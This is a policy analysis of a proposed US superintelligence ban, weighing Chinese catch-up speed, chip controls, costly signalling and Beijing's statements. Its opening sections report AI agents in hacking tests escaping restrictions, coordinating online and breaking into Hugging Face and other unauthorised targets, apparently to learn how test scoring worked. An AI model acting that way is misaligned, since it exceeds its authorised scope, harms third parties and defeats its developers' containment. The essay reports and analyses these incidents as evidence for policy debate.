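The sponsors of the American bill point to an incident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing how well its agents could hack when more than 1,000 of them got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. They broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

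The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it had ended. The sponsors' figure of nearly two weeks is presumably measured from an earlier stage of the breach.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The tests went back to April, so the public learned of some of this months after it happened. According to the sponsors, Meta has also acknowledged an incident.

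OpenAI and Anthropic had asked their agents to practise hacking, and the agents attacked targets that nobody had authorised. The developers had tried to confine the agents and failed, and OpenAI was slow to notice. These incidents fall short of a superintelligence escaping, but they support the claim that leading American laboratories are building systems they cannot reliably contain.

The sponsors name no Chinese company, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often Chinese companies would disclose such an incident. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory had one this year, then hears of none. That chance would fall to 9 per cent if Chinese laboratories disclosed nine incidents in ten, but only to 47 per cent if they disclosed one in ten.

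The second figure is probably closer to the truth. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, and a company that does not publish routine tests seems unlikely to volunteer an embarrassing failure. An agent running on an open-weight model could also misbehave on a customer's computers without the model's developer finding out. A victim might announce an attack, as Hugging Face did, but might not know which model was responsible.

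There are better reasons to think Chinese laboratories have had fewer incidents of this kind. Their agents are less capable, and they have fewer chips to run a thousand agents at once. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, and many real networks are better protected, but a Chinese laboratory could plausibly already have an accident like Anthropic's.

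### Who takes more care

American companies have published more than Chinese companies about what they would do if their models became dangerous, including promises to stop, which the bill's sponsors cite. These promises help only if companies keep them, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause.

American models resist misuse better than Chinese ones in independent tests, though the gap is smaller than the older DeepSeek results suggested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a published trick for getting round refusals. But it never refused to develop working attacks on known software flaws when the request had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models,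 but not as well as closed American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the joint British and American test.

Part of this gap comes from publishing the weights, which an American company could also do. A company with a closed model can watch how people use it, ban a user or withdraw the model. A company can do none of these things once others have downloaded its model's weights.

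Z.ai has shown some caution about this. In August, it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and delayed publishing the weights until it had finished its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. Later that month, Epoch reported that the model could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

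Outside testing also works differently in the two countries. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed frontier models, but so far it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Testers can download Chinese open-weight models without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but only after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model off other people's computers.

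None of these tests measures how well a laboratory confines its own agents during development, which is where OpenAI and Anthropic failed. The evidence that Chinese companies are more careless is therefore fairly good for misuse but weak for loss of control. Open Chinese models can also help with defense. During the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, The Next Web reports.

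### What Chinese companies say they want to build

Chan told Congress in April that DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the Chinese companies that talk about achieving artificial general intelligence. He thought the Chinese industry as a whole was more interested in making models cheap, getting people to use them, and building them into robots and factories, which is also what Chinese policymakers want.

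Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual conference in September 2025 that general intelligence was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He described a final stage in which AI would improve itself. At least one large Chinese company's stated goal is therefore superintelligence, which the American bill would ban.

A chief executive's speech may be partly marketing, and Alibaba's spending is small compared with that of its American rivals. But a company can get close to superintelligence without aiming for it. If self-improving AI comes from better coding and research agents, a laboratory that only wanted to sell such agents would still be getting closer to it.

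### Who is nearest, now and after a halt

The advocates are right that Western laboratories currently create the frontier risk. American laboratories have the strongest models and perhaps ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and they have already lost control of agents in their own tests. If anyone builds a superintelligence in the next few months, it will almost certainly be one of them. The premise is weaker for the misuse of existing models, because the most capable ones that anybody can download are Chinese.

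If a halt across the West began in December 2026, and Chinese laboratories were then six to nine months behind and kept up their past pace, they would catch up between June and September 2027. From then on, the laboratories nearest to superintelligence would be Chinese. At half that pace, they would need 12 to 18 months to catch up.

Chinese laboratories' release plans have slipped. Z.ai's next flagship model may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Moonshot's perhaps not until the middle of that year, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Those dates fit a catch-up in the second half of 2027 better than one in the first half, and the new models may still fall short of the American frontier of late 2026.

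Chinese laboratories will soon have models as capable as those involved in this year's accidents. One of the models in Anthropic's breaches was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. If Chinese laboratories lag by six to nine months, one would match it between October 2026 and January 2027, too soon for an American pause that began now to prevent it.

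## What a Western halt would do to Chinese progress

The catch-up dates at the end of the last section rest on the assumption that Chinese laboratories would keep up their past pace, or half of it, after American ones stopped. But that pace depended partly on American work, because a follower advances both through its own research and by borrowing from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to borrow each month. When it catches up, it has nothing left to borrow and can advance only as fast as its own research allows.

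Casar's claim that a pause would slow China is right in principle, but people dispute how much. The most detailed treatment is a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University. Its inputs are assumptions taken from a scenario, not measurements of America or China, but it shows what anyone who makes a claim about catching up has to believe.

### Why the last stretch is slow

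Gan's index of capability starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at *F* and the follower at *B*, the follower's speed at time *t* is

*a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *r*(*B*) + *δ* × (*F* − *B*)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and grows at the rate *γ* as the follower installs more chips. The help it gets from its own models, *r*(*B*), grows tenfold as *B* rises from 0 to 1. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap, so it borrows less as the gap narrows.

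As a simplified example, suppose the follower's own research stays constant. The follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research and the rest from diffusion, when the leader halts.

| Months since the halt | Gap left (in months of earlier progress) | Follower's speed (1 = before the halt) | Share of that speed from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
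| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, about 4 in this example. If the follower borrowed nothing, *u* would be zero and it would catch up in exactly six months, because the halt would not affect its pace.

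The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model, so the model can't be cited as evidence that China would need a year. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, and then calculated how much diffusion would be needed for both to be true. In the full model, diffusion would have to make up 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. In the simplified version, a 12-month catch-up time implies 94 per cent if the lag is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. Someone who expects China to catch up in about six months could run the same calculation and conclude that diffusion hardly matters.

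At the other extreme, a follower that has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than six months because the leader did the same research earlier, with fewer chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the same amount of research takes half as long a year later.

### Beyond the frozen frontier

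When the follower in Gan's model catches up with the leader, it does research at only about 13 per cent of the speed the leader would achieve at the same point. A permanent American ban would therefore give China the lead after a year, but the world's most advanced AI would then improve at roughly an eighth of the rate the United States would have achieved.

American laboratories at full speed would get from 0 to 1 on the index in 18 months. China alone would get there about 48 months after the halt, according to Gan's equation. The ban would delay the most dangerous systems by about 30 months, far longer than China's lag. This is a better case for acting first than the simple one described earlier, in which an American ban gains only as many months as China is behind.

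A leader that halts temporarily can be overtaken and still finish first. Gan works through a case in which the leader waits 36 months while the follower carries on. The follower passes it after a year, but the leader still reaches the end of the index first, in month 39.6, because it restarts with 64 times as many chips as it had when it stopped. This would not reassure anyone worried about control, since it compresses 18 months of development into 3.6. It also requires American companies to keep installing chips throughout the pause, which the moratorium in Sanders's data-centre bill would prevent.

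A leader that slows down instead of stopping stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, that takes only 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 per cent it normally spends on research. If the leader spends 0.5 per cent on research and a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. Gan's model therefore gives more support to Amodei's proposal to slow down than to a long halt. But a slow leader's lead still shrinks, so it would have less time before being overtaken if it later stopped altogether.

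### Some domestic limits raise the global risk

Gan also estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe before the race is over. He bases the calibration on the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 75 per cent risk, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages themselves. In the first column of figures, the danger ends when one country reaches the end of the index, perhaps because it can then restrain the other. In the second, both countries continue to the end of the index.

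| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both go all the way |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers instead | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down, with 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
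| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies make the leader's own laboratories safer, cutting its risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent if it has no rival. But both slow the leader late in the process, when its models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up and build equally dangerous models with less safety research behind them. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 with older models. On these assumptions, a risk ceiling would be worse than no law, though a legislator could easily choose it as the moderate alternative to a ban.

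A 12-month pause does much better, and this is the most favourable result for acting first. If the first arrival ends the danger, China's participation in that pause would lower the risk only from 29 to 27 per cent. China's participation matters more for longer pauses. A mutual 24-month pause would cut the risk to 7 per cent, while a unilateral one would let the follower overtake.

However, nearly all the benefit comes from the safety research. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger of every later system by almost two thirds, and the pausing country shifts most of its idle research chips to that work. The Sanders–Casar bill, as its sponsors describe it, restricts what companies may train but doesn't specify how they should use their chips instead. Its ban on modifying the largest models could even hinder safety research, much of which consists of retraining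 a model and seeing what changes. A pause under the bill might therefore end up closer to 71 per cent than to 29.

The unilateral result also depends on the first column. If Chinese development continues to the end whatever America does, with half the safety research, a 12-month American pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. When Gan lengthens the full-speed race from 18 months to 36, the best time for a unilateral pause moves from the start to about month 15, and the remaining risk rises to 49 per cent. The later timing fits the argument in *Pause For Thought* that a country that can pause only once should wait before doing so.

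Gan mainly studies a mutual pause, where growing compute causes a different problem. The longer both countries comply, the more chips they accumulate, and the faster a country that then cheated could catch up. In the calibration, a follower that broke the agreement on its first day would need 12 months to draw level, but only 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. The other side would therefore have to inspect more and more closely to detect cheating in time. Using invented values for what each country gains, Gan finds that inspection stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends that to 31.8 months, but if it doubled, the two countries would never sign.

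### How much China borrows

According to Chan, Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large campaigns to copy its models through distillation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. The American companies have begun to share information to stop this. They are both the injured parties and competitors of the Chinese laboratories, but three rivals reporting the same thing is fairly good evidence that it happened. It is much harder to say how far behind Chinese laboratories would be without the copying.

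Chan doubts that distillation explains most of the Chinese laboratories' progress. He thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he lists techniques the laboratories developed themselves. DeepSeek found a way for a model to identify which parts of a long text are relevant to each other with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another method, for texts of up to a million tokens (fragments of words). Alibaba and Moonshot have also worked hard on storing models' numbers less precisely, which makes the models cheaper to run.

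These inventions mostly save computing power. They also came with published papers, and Chinese companies often release detailed technical reports with their models. Chinese laboratories can therefore learn from each other, as Z.ai did. An American halt would not stop that or deprive them of trained people. As many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2022 were Chinese, though some of them presumably worked in America.

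Anthropic gives these inventions less credit, arguing that they have not made up for the shortage of compute. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which require chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". This supports Anthropic's case for export controls, but it also counts against the view that China mainly copies, since a laboratory that only copied would gain less from more chips.

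Gan's equation allows a rough check of how much Chinese progress depends on diffusion. The follower in Gan's calibration is very weak, and its own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. But China has roughly a tenth of America's compute, which by Gan's square-root rule gives it about 32 per cent of America's research speed. A follower needs about 71 per cent of the leader's speed to stay six months behind without help. Diffusion would have to supply the other 39 points, or about 55 per cent of Chinese progress.

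That figure attributes to diffusion all the progress that chips do not explain, so any progress due to Chinese ingenuity would lower it. It would be higher if research depends more heavily on compute than the square-root rule assumes, as Anthropic's argument suggests. It is still probably a better guess than 81 per cent, and using it changes the results a good deal.

| | Gan's calibration | Follower with a tenth of the leader's compute |
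|---|---|---|
| Initial progress from diffusion | 81% | about 55% |
| Time to catch up from six months behind | 12 months | about 9 months |
| Time for the follower alone to reach the end of the index | about 48 months | about 35 months |
| Share of compute the leader must spend on research to keep its lead | 0.86% | 5% |

With a nine-month lag, the same calculation gives about 12 months to catch up. If the West stopped in December 2026, Chinese laboratories would catch up between late summer and the end of 2027, a few months later than if they kept up their past pace. This assumes that the equation holds for present models, although Gan's index starts with more advanced ones. A permanent ban would delay the end of the index by about 17 months instead of 30. If the leader waited 36 months before restarting, the follower would finish first.

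China could also shorten these times by pooling its chips. Explaining an earlier scenario, AI Futures Project pointed out that the compute in a single project is what counts, and that both countries split theirs among several projects. At the time of writing, it estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent in total, and the government gathers two thirds of that into one national project, which would match or exceed OpenAI's compute. A project of that size would be much closer to Gan's 4.4-month case than to the 12-month one.

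Beijing might not want to do this, since it would mean taking chips away from companies that are making money with them. But an American halt would give it more reason to, because China could then take the lead. Washington would also need to notice if Beijing did this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. These would be as useful during a unilateral pause as under a treaty.

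### Chip controls and security

Gan tests several ways of holding the follower back, without considering what they would cost or whether they would work. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion, which would require much better security at American laboratories, lengthens it to 14.9.

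Security is the most effective measure partly because the calibration assumes so much diffusion. If China has a tenth of America's compute, either ending all diffusion when the halt begins or halving China's compute would add two or three months to the time China needs to catch up. Either would be worthwhile, but neither would turn a one-year pause into a safe permanent ban.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, but they could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to a significant amount of computing power.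 Data centres already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of a chip's power, added up across data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the arithmetic used earlier for MIRI's draft treaty, that many H100s running at full capacity would need about three months to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and five months to reach the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. Real training runs use chips less efficiently and would take longer. The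 rule would thus prevent companies from renting enough chips to train the largest models, but a company willing to wait could still train a fairly capable one without a licence.

A company that wants more can apply for a licence, and officials will decide case by case. They review direct sales of some chips to China the same way. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The American government would take a 25 per cent fee on these sales. The strictness of the controls therefore depends on the officials who grant the licences, and they serve a president who has wavered about selling chips to China.

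The November rule may also be vulnerable in court. The agency had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. If Congress banned superintelligence, it could give the agency that authority in the same bill.

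Chan and Anthropic also disagree about how long chip controls help. Chan thinks they slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the medium and long term, by forcing laboratories and chipmakers to work together without American products. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese factories aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips long before the controls began, and sees little evidence that it will challenge the lead of America and its allies. The disagreement matters more for a permanent ban than for a pause, because if Chan is right, controls would help during a pause of a year or two, but a ban that lasted a decade would continue after they had stopped helping.

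A domestic pause might also weaken support for the export controls. If American laboratories stopped training new models, they would presumably buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to press Washington for permission to sell the surplus in China. Campaigners for a pause would then have to defend the controls against Nvidia, though they might find allies among people who want controls for other reasons. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for example, argues for extending the American lead to allow more time for managing the risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

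Better security would have to cover existing Western models, which would remain the best in the world for months during a halt. Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them, but with diminishing returns, because a copy cannot get much better than the original. Stealing the weights would close the whole gap between Chinese and Western models at once. The danger from theft would be greatest at the start of a halt, when the gap was widest, so Western laboratories would need to tighten their security before they stopped development.

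### Work and people that leave

In Gan's analysis, the follower gains no researchers, chips or money when the leader stops. In practice, a ban would give companies and people a reason to move abroad. ControlAI makes this argument against limits on data centres. Current export rules do little to address this risk because they target Chinese companies rather than American companies abroad.

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. But it exempts companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States, provided certain reports are made. An American laboratory halted by a domestic ban could therefore apparently equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless the ban also covered its foreign work. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's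 AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nobody had enforced the Diffusion Rule, but a government trying to keep a halted laboratory from taking its models abroad would want a similar control on weights.

Moving AI work offshore would also undo a halt's effect on China. In Gan's model, Chinese laboratories slow down because the frontier stops moving. If American companies kept it moving from Malaysia or the Emirates, Chinese laboratories would have something new to copy every few months, and security there might be worse than in California. Sanders's data-centre bill would address this by barring chip exports to countries without comparable laws, but that would cause a quarrel with most American allies.

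Researchers could move to China. If this sped up Chinese research by a quarter, China would catch up a little over a month sooner by Gan's formula. A few senior people who knew how the best American models worked could do more harm, because they would bring knowledge that Chinese laboratories now have to infer from the outside. Probably not many would go. As long as chip controls hold, those who left to continue work that America had banned would find far fewer chips in Chinese laboratories than in their old ones, and might prefer London, Paris or Abu Dhabi.

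## Whether China would follow

If Western laboratories stopped in December 2026, Chinese ones would probably need nine to twelve months to catch up, by the estimate in the previous section. China's government would have that long to decide whether its laboratories should stop too. Representative Guthrie thinks it naive to expect China to copy American altruism, but a halt could also change what is in China's own interest.

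### How an American halt could change China's choice

The earlier invented example of America's choice also applies to China, with the same scores: 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, −100 if control is lost, 20 if China builds it and keeps control, and −20 if America does. China has to choose whether to build first, knowing that America may build if China does not.

Building has an expected result of −40 for China if the chance of control is even. Refraining has an expected result of −60 if America then builds, and 0 if it doesn't. If China thinks America is 90 per cent likely to build, the expected result of refraining is −54, so China is better off building. If an American law cut that likelihood to 30 per cent, the expected result of refraining would be −18, and China would be better off refraining.

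| Chance of control, as China sees it | China does better to refrain if America's chance of building is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 90% | China always does better to build |

An American law matters most to a Chinese government that is unsure whether it could control superintelligence. A government that thought control almost impossible should not build it, almost regardless of what America did, and one that was confident of control should build it even if it were certain that America had stopped. This reasoning applies only to superintelligence. China can count on benefits from weaker systems, so it has no similar motive to join a pause on those.

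A halt might also make China less confident that AI can be controlled. Chinese officials can dismiss American warnings as a way to hold China back, because warnings require no sacrifice from America. They would find that harder if America had stopped its own companies, since few governments would give up so much over a danger they did not believe in.

Both effects depend on Beijing believing that America has stopped and will not soon start again.

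### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that, if it built AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, it would not use that AI to destroy them. Without this reassurance, a frightened rival might attack before the AI was finished. Patell and Guest's definition of restraint excludes refusing to build superintelligence at all, so applying their analysis to a halt is an inference.

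Diplomatic assurances are mostly "cheap talk", because a country loses nothing by giving them. Casar hopes that a ban would instead be a "costly signal". Patell and Guest divide costly signals into four kinds, according to when the country bears the loss and whether its later behaviour affects how much it loses.

| Kind of signal | When the country pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
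| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by doing what it said | Building bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it goes to war as threatened |

A signal is informative only if an honest government finds it more worthwhile than a dishonest one does. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an honest government, and 50 to one that plans to dominate its rivals once they have relaxed. If sending the signal means giving up 8 immediately, both will send it, and the rivals will learn nothing. If it means giving up 20, only the dishonest government will send it. A penalty of 60 for breaking the promise would work much better, because the honest government would never incur it and the dishonest one would lose more by cheating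 than it gained.

For this reason, Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs are poor ways to reassure a rival about powerful AI. They see more promise in tying hands and reducible costs, which make cheating less attractive. A country could, for instance, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But the penalty would have to exceed everything the country could gain by dominating the world.

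They identify two general difficulties. The balance of power may shift, and a penalty that looks severe today would matter little to a country that no longer needed allies or trade. Intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may grow more ambitious once domination is within reach.

Patell and Guest still think reassurance may be feasible. A rival may doubt that AI can confer such power, that America will get it, or that America would use it so ruthlessly. If so, a little more confidence may be enough for it to decide against attacking. The promise may also need to hold only until the rival has caught up.

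### What a repealable law would signal

An American ban would impose large sunk costs, including abandoned training runs, lost sales and a shrinking lead. These would be more informative than the sunk costs in Patell and Guest's case, where a dishonest government incurs them and still gets the AI it wants to use against its rivals. A government that really halts does not get that AI, so halting is a greater sacrifice for a government that wants to dominate than for one that does not.

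Whether China would follow depends on whether the halt would permanently end America's lead. In Gan's main calibration, a leader that waited 36 months but kept installing chips still finished first. Beijing would therefore have reason to watch American data centres. If they kept growing, a pause could look like preparation to race ahead later. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would prevent that growth and so make the halt a stronger signal to China, but it would also leave America weaker if China ignored the signal.

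The installment costs are the revenue and progress that American companies would lose each month the law stayed in force. By continuing to accept these losses, a government would show that it still supported the law, which partly addresses the worry about changing intentions. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can do something similar by renewing assurances that would otherwise become less credible over time.

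A statute commits the government because repealing it would be politically damaging. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. They would be more likely to punish the repeal of a domestic ban, because voters who feared superintelligence would oppose repeal for their own sake. Repeal would also require public votes in both chambers of Congress, which would give China some warning.

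But a president could weaken the Sanders–Casar pause without a vote on repeal, by staffing the new department quickly and having it write lenient rules or raise the compute threshold. The permanent ban would be harder to undo, although a president could decline to enforce it. If Congress passed the bill over President Trump's veto, an administration that opposed the law would be responsible for carrying it out from the first day.

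The sponsors' summaries include nothing like an escrow. Under the bill, companies could lose their intellectual property, but that threat ties the companies' hands, not the government's. Congress could create a reducible cost by placing some of the halted companies' chips in a neutral country and returning them once the halt had lasted an agreed time. Few members seem likely to vote for that while China is still training models.

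China would also need to know that no secret American project existed. Patell and Guest think this could require fairly invasive checks, such as tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. A law that stopped private companies might make Chinese intelligence agencies suspect that the work had moved into a military programme. Congress could reduce this suspicion by applying the ban to the government and inviting inspectors, but the law would then begin to resemble a treaty.

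Chinese officials have also recently seen American policy change. The Trump administration loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November.

During a Western halt, power would shift towards China, which could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. A treaty signed at the start would freeze China in second place, so Beijing might prefer to sign after its laboratories had caught up. But by then it might expect to win, and so have less reason to sign.

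### What Chinese law restricts

An American halt, however believable, would not persuade China's government to stop if it wanted to continue. China's AI rules give some evidence of what its leaders worry about.

The binding rules mostly concern AI services that people in China can use. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous system for internal use without breaking them.

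Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that China has also written AI oversight into its cybersecurity law, covering public content and the safety of systems. It adds that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had recently described misuse of AI as a possible threat to political and ideological security and to critical infrastructure. It argues that Chinese leaders treat regulation at home and the international race as separate matters and are not inclined to accept outside limits.

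These rules show that the Chinese state can restrain its AI companies. It could probably order a halt faster than Congress could legislate one. But rules about what a chatbot may tell the public are poor evidence that the Chinese government would want a halt.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

On 14 September 2026, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about calls by Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow AI down. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should develop it openly and inclusively. He said that spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation would disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

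The state newspaper Global Times was blunter in an editorial the day before, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The Associated Press reported this in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). That week, American agencies had accused Chinese developers of aggressively copying American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was common in the industry and that America wanted a monopoly.

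Guo's response clearly counts against Amodei's plan, but it is weaker evidence about a domestic ban. Amodei proposed to slow American companies only while export controls kept China behind, and the reporter's question mentioned his claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, so Guo was not responding to an offer in which America gave something up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety meant if America also restricted China's access to compute. Chinese officials could ask the same about the Sanders–Casar bill, which also relies on export controls.

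Official statements since then have treated the danger more seriously. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expected and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

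The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase can also mean something like "a burst of intelligence." Still, the self-interest argument for a ban works only if a government believes that superintelligence could escape its makers' control, and a leading party journal has now printed that claim.

People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said he would rather slow down slightly and make AI safe than rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. He thought the usual way of training models on human feedback might well fail for a superintelligence. He also said that technologically advanced countries, especially developed ones, had a greater duty not to develop superintelligence blindly while rules were lacking.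 The interviewer complained that some developed countries were pushing ahead at full speed.

This can reasonably encourage advocates of acting first, since an American halt would address a complaint that the party's newspaper printed. But Zeng is a scientist, not an official, and when China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts in English in February, it included a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. China also has an obvious interest in telling the country in the lead to slow down.

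China's official position combines safety with rapid development. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reported his remarks alongside a celebration of Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) says China gives innovation and security equal weight, and opposes using national security as a blanket reason to refuse cooperation. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to be a central forum for AI governance. Beijing might accept a treaty more readily if it appeared to come from such a body and not from Washington.

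### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in principle to a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments' accounts of those later meetings agree on some points and leave others unclear.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
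|---|---|---|
| AI incidents, September | A channel for handling them, with a dialogue planned for November | The same |
| Safety rules, November | Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military decisions, November | Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved | No written statement after the talks included this |

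The incident channel has the best support, since both governments announced it. It is meant to let them communicate about AI incidents and discuss risks and benefits, and it does not restrict what either may build. As the summit ended, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he did not want to open American AI to China while America was at least a year ahead.

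In November he sounded more willing. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but neither identifies a rule that either country has to follow. According to jacquesthibs, China's written record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

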